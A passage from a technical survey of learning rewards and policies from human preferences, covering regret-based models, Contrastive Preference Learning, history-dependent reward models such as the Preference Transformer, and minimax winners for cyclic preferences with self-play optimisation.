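Two later proposals also assume that people look beyond the end of a clip, but they assume less knowledge of optimal behavior. *SP3O* (2026) uses a Q-function and assumes only that the person understands how the policy under evaluation tends to behave, which they could learn by watching its segments. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a person compares clips by their summed reward plus a value for the last state, based on what they believe will happen next. Those beliefs may be wrong, so two people with the same goals can give different answers.

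This last model also differs from regret because it ignores the value of the starting state. The car that escapes with a scrape has a regret of 0, while a car that starts and ends in safety but loses 1 through careless driving has a regret of 1, so the regret model ranks the escape higher. Reward plus end value is −5 for the escape and −1 for the careless drive, which ranks the careless drive higher. A person might reasonably choose either, depending on whether they are grading the driver or choosing which ride to take. The wording of the question probably matters as much here as any general fact about human judgment.

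### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people do judge by regret, most systems trained on their preferences have used the wrong model of those preferences. The usual method learns a function of single steps whose sums over trajectories predict people's choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that this function is a reward if choices follow sums of rewards, but approximates A* if they follow regret. In the second case, the next stage of training uses the approximation of A* as a reward.

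With an exact A*, this mistake is harmless. Best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so the highest possible return from any state is 0, which an agent achieves by always taking a best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. The task also becomes easier, because the agent can identify the best action from the immediate reward without looking ahead. On 100 random grids, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward.

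The trouble comes from fitting errors, especially in the constant that comparisons between segments of equal length leave undetermined. In the race to a goal, a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has −2. If the fit adds 1.5 to both and the agent uses the results as undiscounted rewards, a step forward and back earns a total of 1, so the agent can shuttle back and forth forever. An error in the other direction can give every loop a negative total reward, so that an agent ends the episode even in a task where it should keep going.

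The agent can avoid this by taking the action with the highest fitted advantage in each state instead of treating the function as a reward. Adding a constant to every advantage then doesn't change its choices, and it still steps forward every time. Knox and colleagues compared this greedy rule with the usual procedure in 1,080 runs on small grids. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method did better.

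Subtracting the largest fitted advantage in each state would also make the two methods agree. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if people's preferences were actually based on summed rewards. They recommend including segments that continue after the episode ends, where every further step has a reward of 0. Comparing these with ordinary segments helps determine the constant. In their tests, this moved the largest advantage in each state closer to 0, but some bias towards or against ending the episode often remained.

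The same reinterpretation applies to chatbots. Developers usually fit a score to single replies and train the model to produce high-scoring ones, ignoring their effect on later turns of the conversation. That is an arbitrary choice if the score is a reward, but choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for later turns. This second interpretation holds only if raters consider how a reply will affect the rest of the conversation, and Knox and colleagues offer no evidence from chatbot raters that they do.

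### Any policy's advantage is a valid reward

Even if people judge actions against ordinary play instead of the best play, a reward based on their judgments can still lead to the best policy. Jia and colleagues prove that when the advantage A^μ of any policy μ, good or bad, is used as the per-step reward, the policy with the highest return is also the best policy under the true reward.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, a result from 2002:

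expected sum of A^μ along π's trajectories = J(π) − J(μ)

On average, A^μ at each step equals the step's reward plus the change in V^μ. Summed over a trajectory, the changes cancel as before, leaving only −V^μ(s₁), which is −J(μ). J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so subtracting it from every policy's return doesn't change their ranking.

Q-functions lack this property. Jia and colleagues show it with a two-step task. From state a, one action leads to state b and the other to state c, and neither earns anything. In b, the agent can then earn 1 or 0, and in c it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to go to b and earn 1. Let μ be a policy that goes to b but picks the worse action in both b and c. These are the scores for going to each state and then choosing the better action there:

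| Route | True reward | Using μ's Q-function | Using μ's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

The Q-function makes the route through c look best because it counts some reward twice, and following that route loses 1/3. The first step gets credit for the 1/2 that μ would earn from c, and the second step then gets the full 2/3 as well. The advantage removes the double counting by subtracting what μ would have earned from c.

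If people judge actions against an imperfect policy, the agent should treat the fitted advantage function as a reward and plan over the whole trajectory. Greedily choosing the action with the highest advantage works for A*, but it can fail for the advantage of an arbitrary policy. In state a, the action that leads to c has the higher advantage, 1/2 against 0, so the greedy rule would choose the wrong route.

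Jia and colleagues also bound the harm from estimation error. If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of e, and the training algorithm gets within ε of the best return under it, the final policy loses at most

2H · √C · e + ε

Here C is the state-action concentrability of the worst-covered policy, computed with the distribution used to measure the error instead of the data distribution. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Estimating A^μ usually involves running μ from many points and recording the outcomes, which isn't possible with a fixed set of comparisons.

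### Learning the policy directly

If the fitted function is A* and the greedy rule is enough, learning a reward first seems unnecessary. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removed that step. Their method, CPL, uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random behaviour to the return, weighted by a number α. In that setting the optimal policy and its advantage determine each other:

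A*(s, a) = α ln π*(a | s)

Substituting this into the regret model leaves only the policy. When people prefer segment x to segment y, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( α · [sum of γ^t ln π(a_t | s_t) over x] − α · [the same sum over y] )

Suppose α is 1 and two one-step clips start in the same state. If the policy gives the first clip's action a probability of 0.8 and the second clip's action 0.2, the predicted preference for the first is 80 percent. If people choose it 90 percent of the time, the fit moves the policy towards 0.9 and 0.1. Training is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward network, Q-function or simulated experience. (Direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models, is the special case in which both segments have one step and the same starting state.)

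The policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, which also rules out adding a constant to every advantage. Adding 1.5, for example, would make the probabilities add up to about 4.5. Hejna and colleagues prove that the function CPL learns is always the optimal advantage for some reward, and that with unlimited regret-based comparisons CPL recovers the optimal policy for the judge's own reward.

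With limited data, very different policies can fit the preferences equally well. Suppose people choose two recorded actions in the same state equally often. A policy that gives each action a probability of 40 percent fits this perfectly, and so does one that gives each 1 percent and puts the other 98 percent on an action absent from the data. To favor the first policy, Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ at 1/2, the loss is about 0.95 for the first policy and 2.4 for the second. This keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, which is also the aim of pessimism, but their convergence theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and doesn't establish how much coverage a finite dataset needs.

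The experiments tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline, P-IQL, fits a per-step reward to the comparisons and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. When the policies received the positions of objects and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the policies received images instead, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally with that amount of comparison data, but CPL did better on four tasks when the labels covered every pair of segments. CPL also trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

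The labels in those tests came from a program that calculated regret with the help of an expert policy, so CPL's model of the judge was correct by construction. P-IQL benefited from these labels too, since they gave it a well-shaped reward. A smaller test with 100 or 500 real human comparisons per dataset gave mixed results. The table shows scores on simulated walking and hopping robots, where 100 is roughly expert level. Preference Transformer is a method with a more elaborate reward network:

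| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

For this test, Hejna and colleagues trained a separate model to predict people's choices between whole segments, then used it to label many more pairs for CPL. They suggest that CPL did badly on the Walker replay data because one person labelled it using rules fixed in advance, which may not reflect regret. They offered this explanation after seeing the result and didn't test it. If this is correct, CPL is vulnerable when people judge by something other than regret, because it has no later planning stage to correct a misread preference.

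## Reward models that depend on history

The summed-reward and regret models both score an action by the state in which the agent takes it, so earlier events affect the score only if the state records them. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) built simulated tasks in which the state omits information that the reward depends on. In one task, Key, an agent moves around a square and earns 1 for every step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already entered another zone to collect a key. The state contains only the agent's position.

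### A preference that position cannot express

Suppose an episode of the Key task has two halves. In the first half, the agent either fetches the key and returns to its starting point or waits there. In the second half, it either spends five steps in the treasure zone or waits again. Only one combination earns anything:

| | Then visits the treasure | Then waits |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the key | 5 | 0 |
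| Waits | 0 | 0 |

A reward that depends only on the position, the action and the time step can't reproduce these scores. Both versions of the first half end in the same place at the same time, so the rewards in the second half can't depend on which version the agent followed. Fetching the key would therefore have to add the same amount to the score in both columns, but in the table it adds 5 in the left column and 0 in the right. A Bradley–Terry judge would prefer the agent with the key about 99 percent of the time when both agents go on to the treasure and half the time when both wait, and such a reward can't match both rates.

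The agent also needs to remember whether it has fetched the key. If it sees only its position, it can't act well even with the right reward, because the starting point looks the same before and after.

Some missing state information is easier to add. In another task, Timer, the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step afterwards. A reward based only on position fails here too, but adding the time step to the state fixes this.

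### Learning a memory from return labels

Early and colleagues let the reward depend on a hidden state that builds up over the trajectory. Write m_t for this memory:

R(τ) = the sum of r(s_t, a_t, m_{t+1}) over all steps, where m_{t+1} = f(m_t, s_t, a_t)

In the Key task, the memory m starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the agent enters the key zone. The memory can represent a fact about the environment that the state omits, or something in the judge's mind, such as a mood worsened by earlier events. The mathematics is the same in both cases. The memory can affect the reward but not the environment's transitions, so the model does not cover a key that also opens a door.

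The learner has to infer r, f and the starting memory from labels on whole trajectories. Early and colleagues treat this as multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a bag of items and the items' individual labels are unknown. Here the trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items.

Early and colleagues used return labels rather than comparisons in their main experiments. A program calculated each trajectory's true return, and the models learned to predict it by minimizing squared error. They acknowledge that returns are more informative than comparisons, which people find easier to give, and that learning from comparisons would require a different loss.

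They compared four models. The first is a Markovian network that scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other three use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the steps in order and updates a small vector as it goes. One LSTM model predicts the return from the vector at the end of the trajectory. To get a step's reward from it, one subtracts the return it predicts just before the step from the return it predicts just after. Another computes a reward from the vector at every step and adds the rewards up. The last does the same but also feeds the current state and action directly into the reward, which leaves the vector free to record the past. These are the mean squared errors on the Key task:

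| Model | Error in the return | Error in each step's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian network | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, rewards by subtraction | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, rewards at every step | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, rewards at every step plus current step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The subtraction model predicts returns best, but on average its step rewards are hardly better than the Markovian network's. Its training loss covers only the prediction at the end of each trajectory, so the predictions halfway through can be badly wrong. A model with all the memory it needs can therefore fit trajectory totals well and still produce poor step rewards.

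Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and added the learned memory to each agent's state. The last LSTM model produced the best agents. On Timer and a modified Lunar Lander game, these agents beat agents trained with the true reward and the true hidden state, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use. Agents that had the true reward but no memory did poorly.

In the Lunar Lander task, a craft must stay on its pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover. Only agents trained with the last model reliably learned to hover. This result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because many training runs stalled and Early and colleagues evaluated only the best five of the ten models for this task.

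The method tolerated bad labels well. Early and colleagues swapped returns between trajectories in the four navigation tasks. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30 percent of the labels before the last model did as badly as the Markovian network with perfect labels. They did not test the method on human labels.

### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, brought history-dependent rewards to human comparisons. Their model changes the summed-reward score in two ways. The reward for a step can depend on everything earlier in the segment, and some steps count more than others:

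score(x) = w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_H r̂_H

P(x ≻ y) = σ(score(x) − score(y))

Here H is the length of the segment. The reward r̂_t depends on steps 1 to t, while the weight w_t depends on the whole segment. Kim and colleagues include the weights because people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments.

A transformer network computes both. Its main operation, attention, gives each step an output that is a weighted average of information from other steps. The first part of the network uses causal attention, which means that its output for step t, a vector e_t, summarises the segment only up to that step.

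The second part is a preference attention layer. From each e_t it computes a query vector q_t, a key vector k_t and a single number, which is the reward r̂_t. Attention here runs in both directions, so each step can draw on later steps as well as earlier ones. The weight that step i places on step t is

a_it = exp(q_i · k_t) / [exp(q_i · k₁) + … + exp(q_i · k_H)]

and w_t is the average of a_it over all steps i.

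In a two-step segment, if the first step places weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the two steps and the second places 0.1 and 0.9, the average weights are 0.3 and 0.7. With rewards of 1 and 3, the segment's score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4.

The weights add up to 1, so a segment's score is a weighted average of its rewards, not a sum. Adding a constant to every reward raises every segment's score by that constant, regardless of segment length. Comparisons between segments of different lengths therefore can't determine the constant, although they do in the summed-reward model.

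To get a reward for training a policy, Kim and colleagues feed the latest 100 steps into the network, take r̂_t for the current step and discard w_t. The weight is awkward to use in a reward because it depends on later steps. But without it, the policy maximises something other than the score used to predict the preferences. Suppose a second segment has rewards of 3 and 2 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Its score is 2.2, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first segment, which scores 2.4. Without the weights, however, the second segment totals 5 and the first only 4. The usual argument that a good fit leads to a good policy therefore doesn't apply, and the case for the method depends on experiments.

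### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues compared the Preference Transformer with a Markovian network and with the last of Early and colleagues' LSTM models, which they refitted to comparisons. Both baselines give every step equal weight. The tasks were AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, walking and hopping robots, and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset. They then trained each policy on fixed data with the same offline algorithm. The table gives average scores over eight runs, with the arm's scores as success rates:

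| Tasks | True reward | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

A second experiment makes the averages weaker evidence for history-dependent rewards. Kim and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that always chose the segment with the higher sum of true per-step rewards. This program ignores history, yet on AntMaze the Preference Transformer still scored 50 and the Markovian network 26. Most of the AntMaze gain therefore need not come from modeling how people use history. Kim and colleagues suggest that the Preference Transformer learns a better-shaped reward, which is easier for the policy to learn from.

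On walking and hopping, the Preference Transformer and the Markovian network both scored 80 with the program's labels, but the Preference Transformer scored 21 points higher with human labels. That gap could reflect history-dependent judgment, but most of it comes from one dataset, where the Preference Transformer scored 85 and the Markovian network 12. Without that dataset, the Preference Transformer averages 83 and the Markovian network 79.

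In a more convincing test, a hopping robot had to do two backflips in one jump, which requires a reward that tracks the number of rotations. With 300 human comparisons, the robot learned to do this using the Preference Transformer but failed using a Markovian reward.

In the main experiments, the policies saw only the current state, even though their rewards depended on the past. When Kim and colleagues also gave each policy the previous step's predicted reward, the Preference Transformer's scores fell from 49 to 38 on AntMaze and from 84 to 77 on walking and hopping. They suspect the scores fell because other researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for ordinary states. A single number also holds little information about the past, so this is weak evidence against giving the policy a memory.

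### Whether the gains held

Two later papers bear on whether the advantage is real. The more direct test comes from Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, who compared a Markovian network with two newer transformers on labels from crowdworkers. PrefMMT processes states and actions separately before combining them. PrefMoE extends it with four parallel networks for the combining stage, so that each can specialise in a different way of judging. Both add up history-dependent rewards without importance weights:

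| Tasks | Markovian | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping | 61 | 77 | 84 |
| AntMaze | 26 | 49 | 55 |
| Robot arm | 63 | 73 | 75 |

So history-based models kept their lead with new labels and new networks, although Yuan and colleagues didn't test the Preference Transformer itself. On a window-closing task, however, the Markovian network did slightly better, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the fixed sequence of movements, on which annotators hardly disagreed. The lead also depended on label quality. After the researchers flipped a further 30 percent of the labels on the walking, running and hopping tasks, PrefMMT scored 57 and a Markovian method that filters out suspicious labels scored 60, while PrefMoE stayed well ahead of both.

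None of these comparisons separates the effect of history from the effect of network architecture. The Markovian baselines are simple feedforward networks, and a transformer given only the current step might close part of the performance gap.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) reran the Preference Transformer on Kim and colleagues' original labels for the four walking and hopping datasets. The average score was 87, compared with 84 in the original experiments, so the original scores held up. The rerun did not include a Markovian baseline, so the size of the Preference Transformer's advantage over one remains unconfirmed.

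Rajaram and colleagues left out AntMaze because, they report, An and colleagues discovered in 2023 that the environment randomised its goals incorrectly. With the bug fixed, leading offline algorithms scored below 12 even with the true reward. The Preference Transformer's largest gain therefore comes from a faulty benchmark and deserves little weight.

Rajaram and colleagues also checked how well the Preference Transformer recovers the true reward for each step. With the original labels, the correlation between predicted and true rewards was 0.04 and −0.09 on the two hopping datasets and 0.34 and 0.50 on the two walking datasets. On the dataset with the negative correlation, the policy trained on the predicted rewards scored 90, compared with 81 for a policy trained on the true reward. Potential-based shaping could explain this mismatch. But given these correlations, one shouldn't read the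 network's rewards as a record of which steps were good.

SARA, Rajaram and colleagues' own method, rewards each step according to how closely the trajectory so far resembles the preferred segments as a group. With the labels intact, it did no better overall than the Preference Transformer, scoring higher on three of six datasets. Its advantage appeared when they flipped some of the labels. With 20 percent flipped, the Preference Transformer's score on one hopping dataset fell from 74 to 50, while SARA's fell from 85 to 83.

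### Adding the whole history to the state

One extra bit makes the Key task's reward Markovian, and a similar change works for any score at all. Replace the state at step h with the entire history up to that point:

s̃_h = (s₁, a₁, …, s_{h−1}, a_{h−1}, s_h)

This is still a Markov decision process. The next history consists of the current one plus the action and the next state, and the probability of that next state is P_h(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h), as before. At the last step, the history and the action together make up the complete trajectory. For any trajectory score G, one can therefore set the reward to 0 at every earlier step and let

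r_H(s̃_H, a_H) = G(τ)

The rewards then add up to G(τ) on every trajectory, which is all the proof requires. (Cyclic preferences remain out of reach, because no score matches them.)

Adding the history to the state worsens coverage because the last state-action pair then identifies the entire trajectory, as in Jiang and Xie's tree. C_sa therefore rises to C_traj. In the task with 10 independent steps, it rises from 2 to 1,024. Text generation has the same problem when the state is the full text so far.

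A learner that conditions on the full history can't pool data from different routes to the same position. The Key task has five actions and 100 steps, so there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible action sequences. But adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has the key only doubles the number of states.

### When a short memory is enough

A short memory keeps only a summary of the history. Histories with the same summary share data, so C_sa with a short memory lies between its original value and C_traj.

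For this to work, the agent must be able to update the summary from its old value and the current step. The summary must also retain enough information that, if two histories end in the same state with the same summary, replacing one continuation with another changes the score by the same amount after both. Position alone fails this test in the Key task because visiting the treasure instead of waiting adds 5 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. Position plus the key bit passes. A window of recent steps, such as the one in the Preference Transformer, passes only if nothing before the window still matters. In a longer version of the Key task, a 100-step window would not include the collection of a key 101 steps ago.

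A learned memory has to pass the same test on the trajectories that the new policy produces, and fitting old trajectories doesn't ensure that it will. Early and colleagues plotted the memory of their best Key model, which stored the past in only two numbers. The results were encouraging, with histories that included the key in a separate region from those that didn't. However, an error in such a memory can carry over to every later step. For example, if the model records a key whenever the agent passes close to the key zone, a policy can learn to skip the key and still collect the predicted reward.

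A short memory can still take a lot of data to cover, because the data must reach its important values often and those values may be rare. Suppose an agent earns a reward at the end for typing a six-digit code, and the data come from random typing. If the state already includes the time step, expressing the reward takes only one more bit, which records whether all the digits so far are correct. But random typing produces the whole code only once in a million attempts, so C_sa rises from 10 without the bit to 1,000,000 with it, as high as with the full history.

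Early and colleagues made sure of this in the Key task. They generated trajectories from random actions and selected 5,000 so that half reached the treasure with the key, a quarter collected the key but didn't reach the treasure afterwards, and a quarter never collected the key. Choosing those proportions required knowing that the key mattered. Someone with only a fixed set of recordings and a judge's preferences doesn't know this in advance, and can't add the missing trajectories after finding out.

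## Preferences that no reward explains

A reward that can depend on enough of the trajectory's history can reproduce any score for whole trajectories, but it can't reproduce cyclic preferences. Suppose 70 percent of judges prefer trajectory A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. No score can predict all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

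If each pair appears equally often in the data, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three trajectories the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as guessing, while a table of the true win probabilities has a loss of 0.61.

Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of the judges rank three trajectories A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) argues that pooling many judges' answers makes such cycles likely. Psychologists have also found cycles in individual people's choices.

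### The minimax winner

Without a score, "the best policy" needs a new definition. Swamy and colleagues take one from social choice theory, which studies how groups choose between options. The minimax winner, also called the von Neumann winner, is the policy that does best against its most damaging opponent:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum of P(π ≻ π′) over all opposing policies π′

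Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers a trajectory from π to one from π′. Always choosing A gives a minimum of 30 percent, because C beats A. A policy that chooses A, B and C at random with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C has these win rates:

- against A: 0.5 + 0.2(p_C − p_B)
- against B: 0.5 + 0.2(p_A − p_C)
- against C: 0.5 + 0.2(p_B − p_A)

The three differences add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one win rate is below 50 percent. The minimax winner chooses each trajectory a third of the time. A minimax winner always exists and wins at least half the time against every opponent.

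The shares are less obvious when the majorities differ. In a three-way cycle, each trajectory's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If 90 percent of judges now prefer A to B, A's margin over B is 80 points, while the margins for the other two pairs are 40. The minimax winner therefore gives C a share of one half and A and B a quarter each. A's larger margin over B raises C's share because only B beats C, and choosing B has become riskier.

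A Bradley–Terry model fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would instead give A the highest score, because A wins most often. A policy trained to maximise that score always chooses A and loses to C 70 percent of the time. Swamy and colleagues use a similar example to prove that reward-based training and direct preference optimization can each fail to find the minimax winner, even with a penalty that keeps the policy random.

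Even with randomising, 70 percent of judges in the original cycle would have preferred one of the other trajectories to whichever one the policy produces. The 50 percent guarantee holds on average over many uses, so it matters less for a one-off decision.

Swamy and colleagues state that the minimax winner is the best policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, add the condition that transitions are deterministic. Without that condition, the minimax winner can have a lower average return than another policy. For example, a safe plan might always return 5, while a gamble returns 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The gamble has the higher average return, 8, but a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the safe plan's trajectory about 60 percent of the time. If these are the only plans, the minimax winner is the safe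 one, because a win counts the same whatever its margin.

### Self-play

The usual way to find a minimax winner is to train two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players that start with the same policy and use the same learning rule would remain identical throughout. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), repeats four steps:

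1. The current policy produces a trajectory.
2. A judge compares it with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100.
3. The share of comparisons that it wins becomes its reward.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

In the 70 percent cycle, suppose the policy chooses A 60 percent of the time and B and C 20 percent each. Against trajectories from this policy, A wins 50 percent of comparisons, B wins 42 percent and C wins 58 percent. The update therefore makes C more common. Once C is common enough, B has the highest win share, and later A does. Because the reward changes with the policy, SPO can handle a cycle that no fixed reward can represent.

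The policy may keep circling, but its average over the training run approaches the minimax winner. For T rounds and |A| possible actions, the theoretical version of SPO comes within

8H · √(ln|A| / T)

of it, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1 and a certain loss as −1. With 10 steps and five actions, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes about a million rounds. If one policy beats all the others by a clear margin, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/T instead.

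The practical version returns the single policy that does best on validation data instead of the average. When preferences are cyclic, that policy can be far from the minimax winner, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Credit for single steps

The win share scores a whole trajectory, but the learning algorithm needs a value for each action. In the theoretical version, the value of an action after a given history is the average win share of the trajectories that begin with that history and action. The update raises the probability of actions with positive advantages. This method assigns credit correctly even when the judge's preferences depend on earlier events, but it requires separate estimates for every possible history.

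The practical version divides the win share equally among the steps. If a 10-step trajectory wins 70 percent of its comparisons, each step gets a reward of 0.07. The rewards still add up to the win share, so the division doesn't change which policies are best. As with fitted sums, the algorithm distinguishes good steps from bad ones only by seeing them in many trajectories with different results.

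This can make it hard for the network to predict future reward from the current state, because the same action in the same state earns 0.07 in one trajectory and 0.03 in another. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that the equal division made learning much faster in practice.

### Experiments with cycles and history

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a per-step reward network that they kept refitting to new comparisons during training. All the experiments used programs as judges.

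One experiment had three options and three groups of simulated judges in varying proportions. Over 50 million training steps, SPO's average choices almost exactly matched the minimax winner. The policy trained on the reward network usually settled on a single option. Refitting the network more often should in theory have helped, since the reward could then change with the policy as it does in SPO, but it made training unstable.

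Another experiment used a four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge preferred finishing positions up to 45 degrees further round the circle and also rewarded distance from the centre, up to a radius of 10. Every direction therefore loses to one slightly ahead of it. Swamy and colleagues couldn't calculate the minimax winner, but by symmetry it should favour all directions equally. During training, the robot's finishing position moved in full circles with a radius of about 10. This matches the expected answer only on average, because the policy favoured different directions at different times.

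To test preferences that depend on history, the researchers asked for the most total reward but set a limit on the reward earned in the last quarter of an episode. A robot that behaves the same way throughout and stays within the limit can earn at most four times that limit in total. SPO consistently earned more than this, while the policy trained on the reward network often failed to. SPO's policies saw only the current state, so they had to learn to slow down without a record of the reward already earned.

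The result shows that SPO can handle history-dependent preferences, but not that such preferences require SPO. A score for whole trajectories can express this goal, so a reward network with memory might have done as well, but Swamy and colleagues didn't test one.

On tasks where an ordinary per-step reward determined the preferences, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward network, using 1 million comparisons to the network's 2.5 million. When the researchers flipped some of the comparison results at random, SPO matched the reward network on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A fitted reward network averages out errors across similar trajectories, while SPO uses each result directly.

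Even 1 million comparisons is far more than people could supply. For a fixed dataset, Swamy and colleagues propose fitting a general preference model, then running SPO with that model as the judge, but they didn't try this.

### What the earlier reductions assume

SPO builds on work by Wang and colleagues, who asked whether existing reinforcement learning algorithms can solve preference problems with little extra work. Their answer depends on what one assumes about the preferences.

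If a reward explains the preferences, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can run almost unchanged, using an interface that keeps a set of candidate rewards. When the algorithm needs a trajectory's reward, the interface supplies it directly if the candidates nearly agree. Otherwise, a judge repeatedly compares the trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory, and the interface converts the win rate into the difference in return between the two. The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with the true reward.

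However, the number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the link function's smallest slope. With the logistic curve, allowing gaps of up to 10 instead of 5 multiplies that term by about 20,000. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could avoid this.

The link function must also be known. Suppose the best of three outcomes beats the middle one 70 percent of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80 percent, and the best beats the worst 90.3 percent. The logistic curve fits these rates if the two gaps between neighbouring outcomes are 0.85 and 1.39. Another curve fits them with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. Now offer a choice between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 61 percent chance of the best outcome and a 39 percent chance of the worst. The gamble is slightly worse than the middle outcome under the logistic curve and slightly better under the other one, so even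 perfect knowledge of the win rates doesn't settle the choice. (Wang and colleagues print the two odds in reverse, which makes the gamble worse under both curves.)

If no reward function explains the judges' preferences but the judges look only at the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, two learners can play against each other in separate copies of the environment. After each comparison, the winner gets a reward of 1 at the last step and the loser gets 0. This reward is per-step because it depends on no part of the learner's trajectory except the final state. It also changes whenever the opponent changes, so each learner needs an algorithm that tolerates arbitrary changes in reward from one episode to the next. Efficient algorithms of this kind exist for small sets of states and actions and for some environments with linear structure.

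The problem is harder when judges consider the entire trajectory. Wang and colleagues treat this case as a game in which each player sees only its own history. Their method assumes that the true preference function and transition probabilities each lie in a known class of candidates. It chooses policies using the most favourable candidates that fit the data, then collects new trajectories to check those candidates. Their guarantee bounds the amount of data this requires, but not the amount of computation.

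Wang and colleagues left open whether a single-player algorithm could find the minimax winner. SPO is such an algorithm, but its reward keeps changing and its guarantee requires policies that can use the full history.

### Pessimism against every opponent

All these methods can request new comparisons. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) also considers fixed data. It treats a language model as the policy and each complete response as a single action, and seeks a minimax winner with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

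Their pessimistic algorithm extends the idea of planning for the least favourable reward to planning for the least favourable preference function:

1. Find the preference function P̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. Keep every candidate P whose predictions are close to those of P̂ on the recorded pairs. With N candidates and a tolerated failure probability of δ, the squared differences may add up to at most ln(N/δ).
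3. Score each policy by its lowest win rate over all opponents and all the remaining candidates, adjusted for the penalty, and choose the policy with the highest score.

With n comparisons, the loss compared with the true minimax winner π* is at most

4 · √(2 ln(N/δ) · C / n)

C is the coverage coefficient, which is the largest value, over all opponents π′ and candidates P, of

(average difference between P and P̂ when π* plays π′)² / (average squared difference on the data's pairs)

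With 1,000 candidates, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes about 32,000 comparisons if C is 1 and 3.2 million if C is 100.

C is small only if the data show how π* performs against every opponent, including poor ones. Suppose response X beats both Y and Z 70 percent of the time, so X is the minimax winner if one ignores the penalty. The data contain many comparisons of X with Y but none that involve Z. If the candidates allow any win rate for Z, the algorithm must account for the possibility that Z always beats X. Choosing X then scores 0. Choosing X half the time and Z half the time gets the highest score, 25 percent, because Z at least ties with itself. Pessimism thus gives half the weight to a response that nobody has judged, even though the data cover X thoroughly.

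When a score exists, A's quality doesn't depend on its opponent, so a pessimistic method such as FREEHAND needn't cover every opponent.

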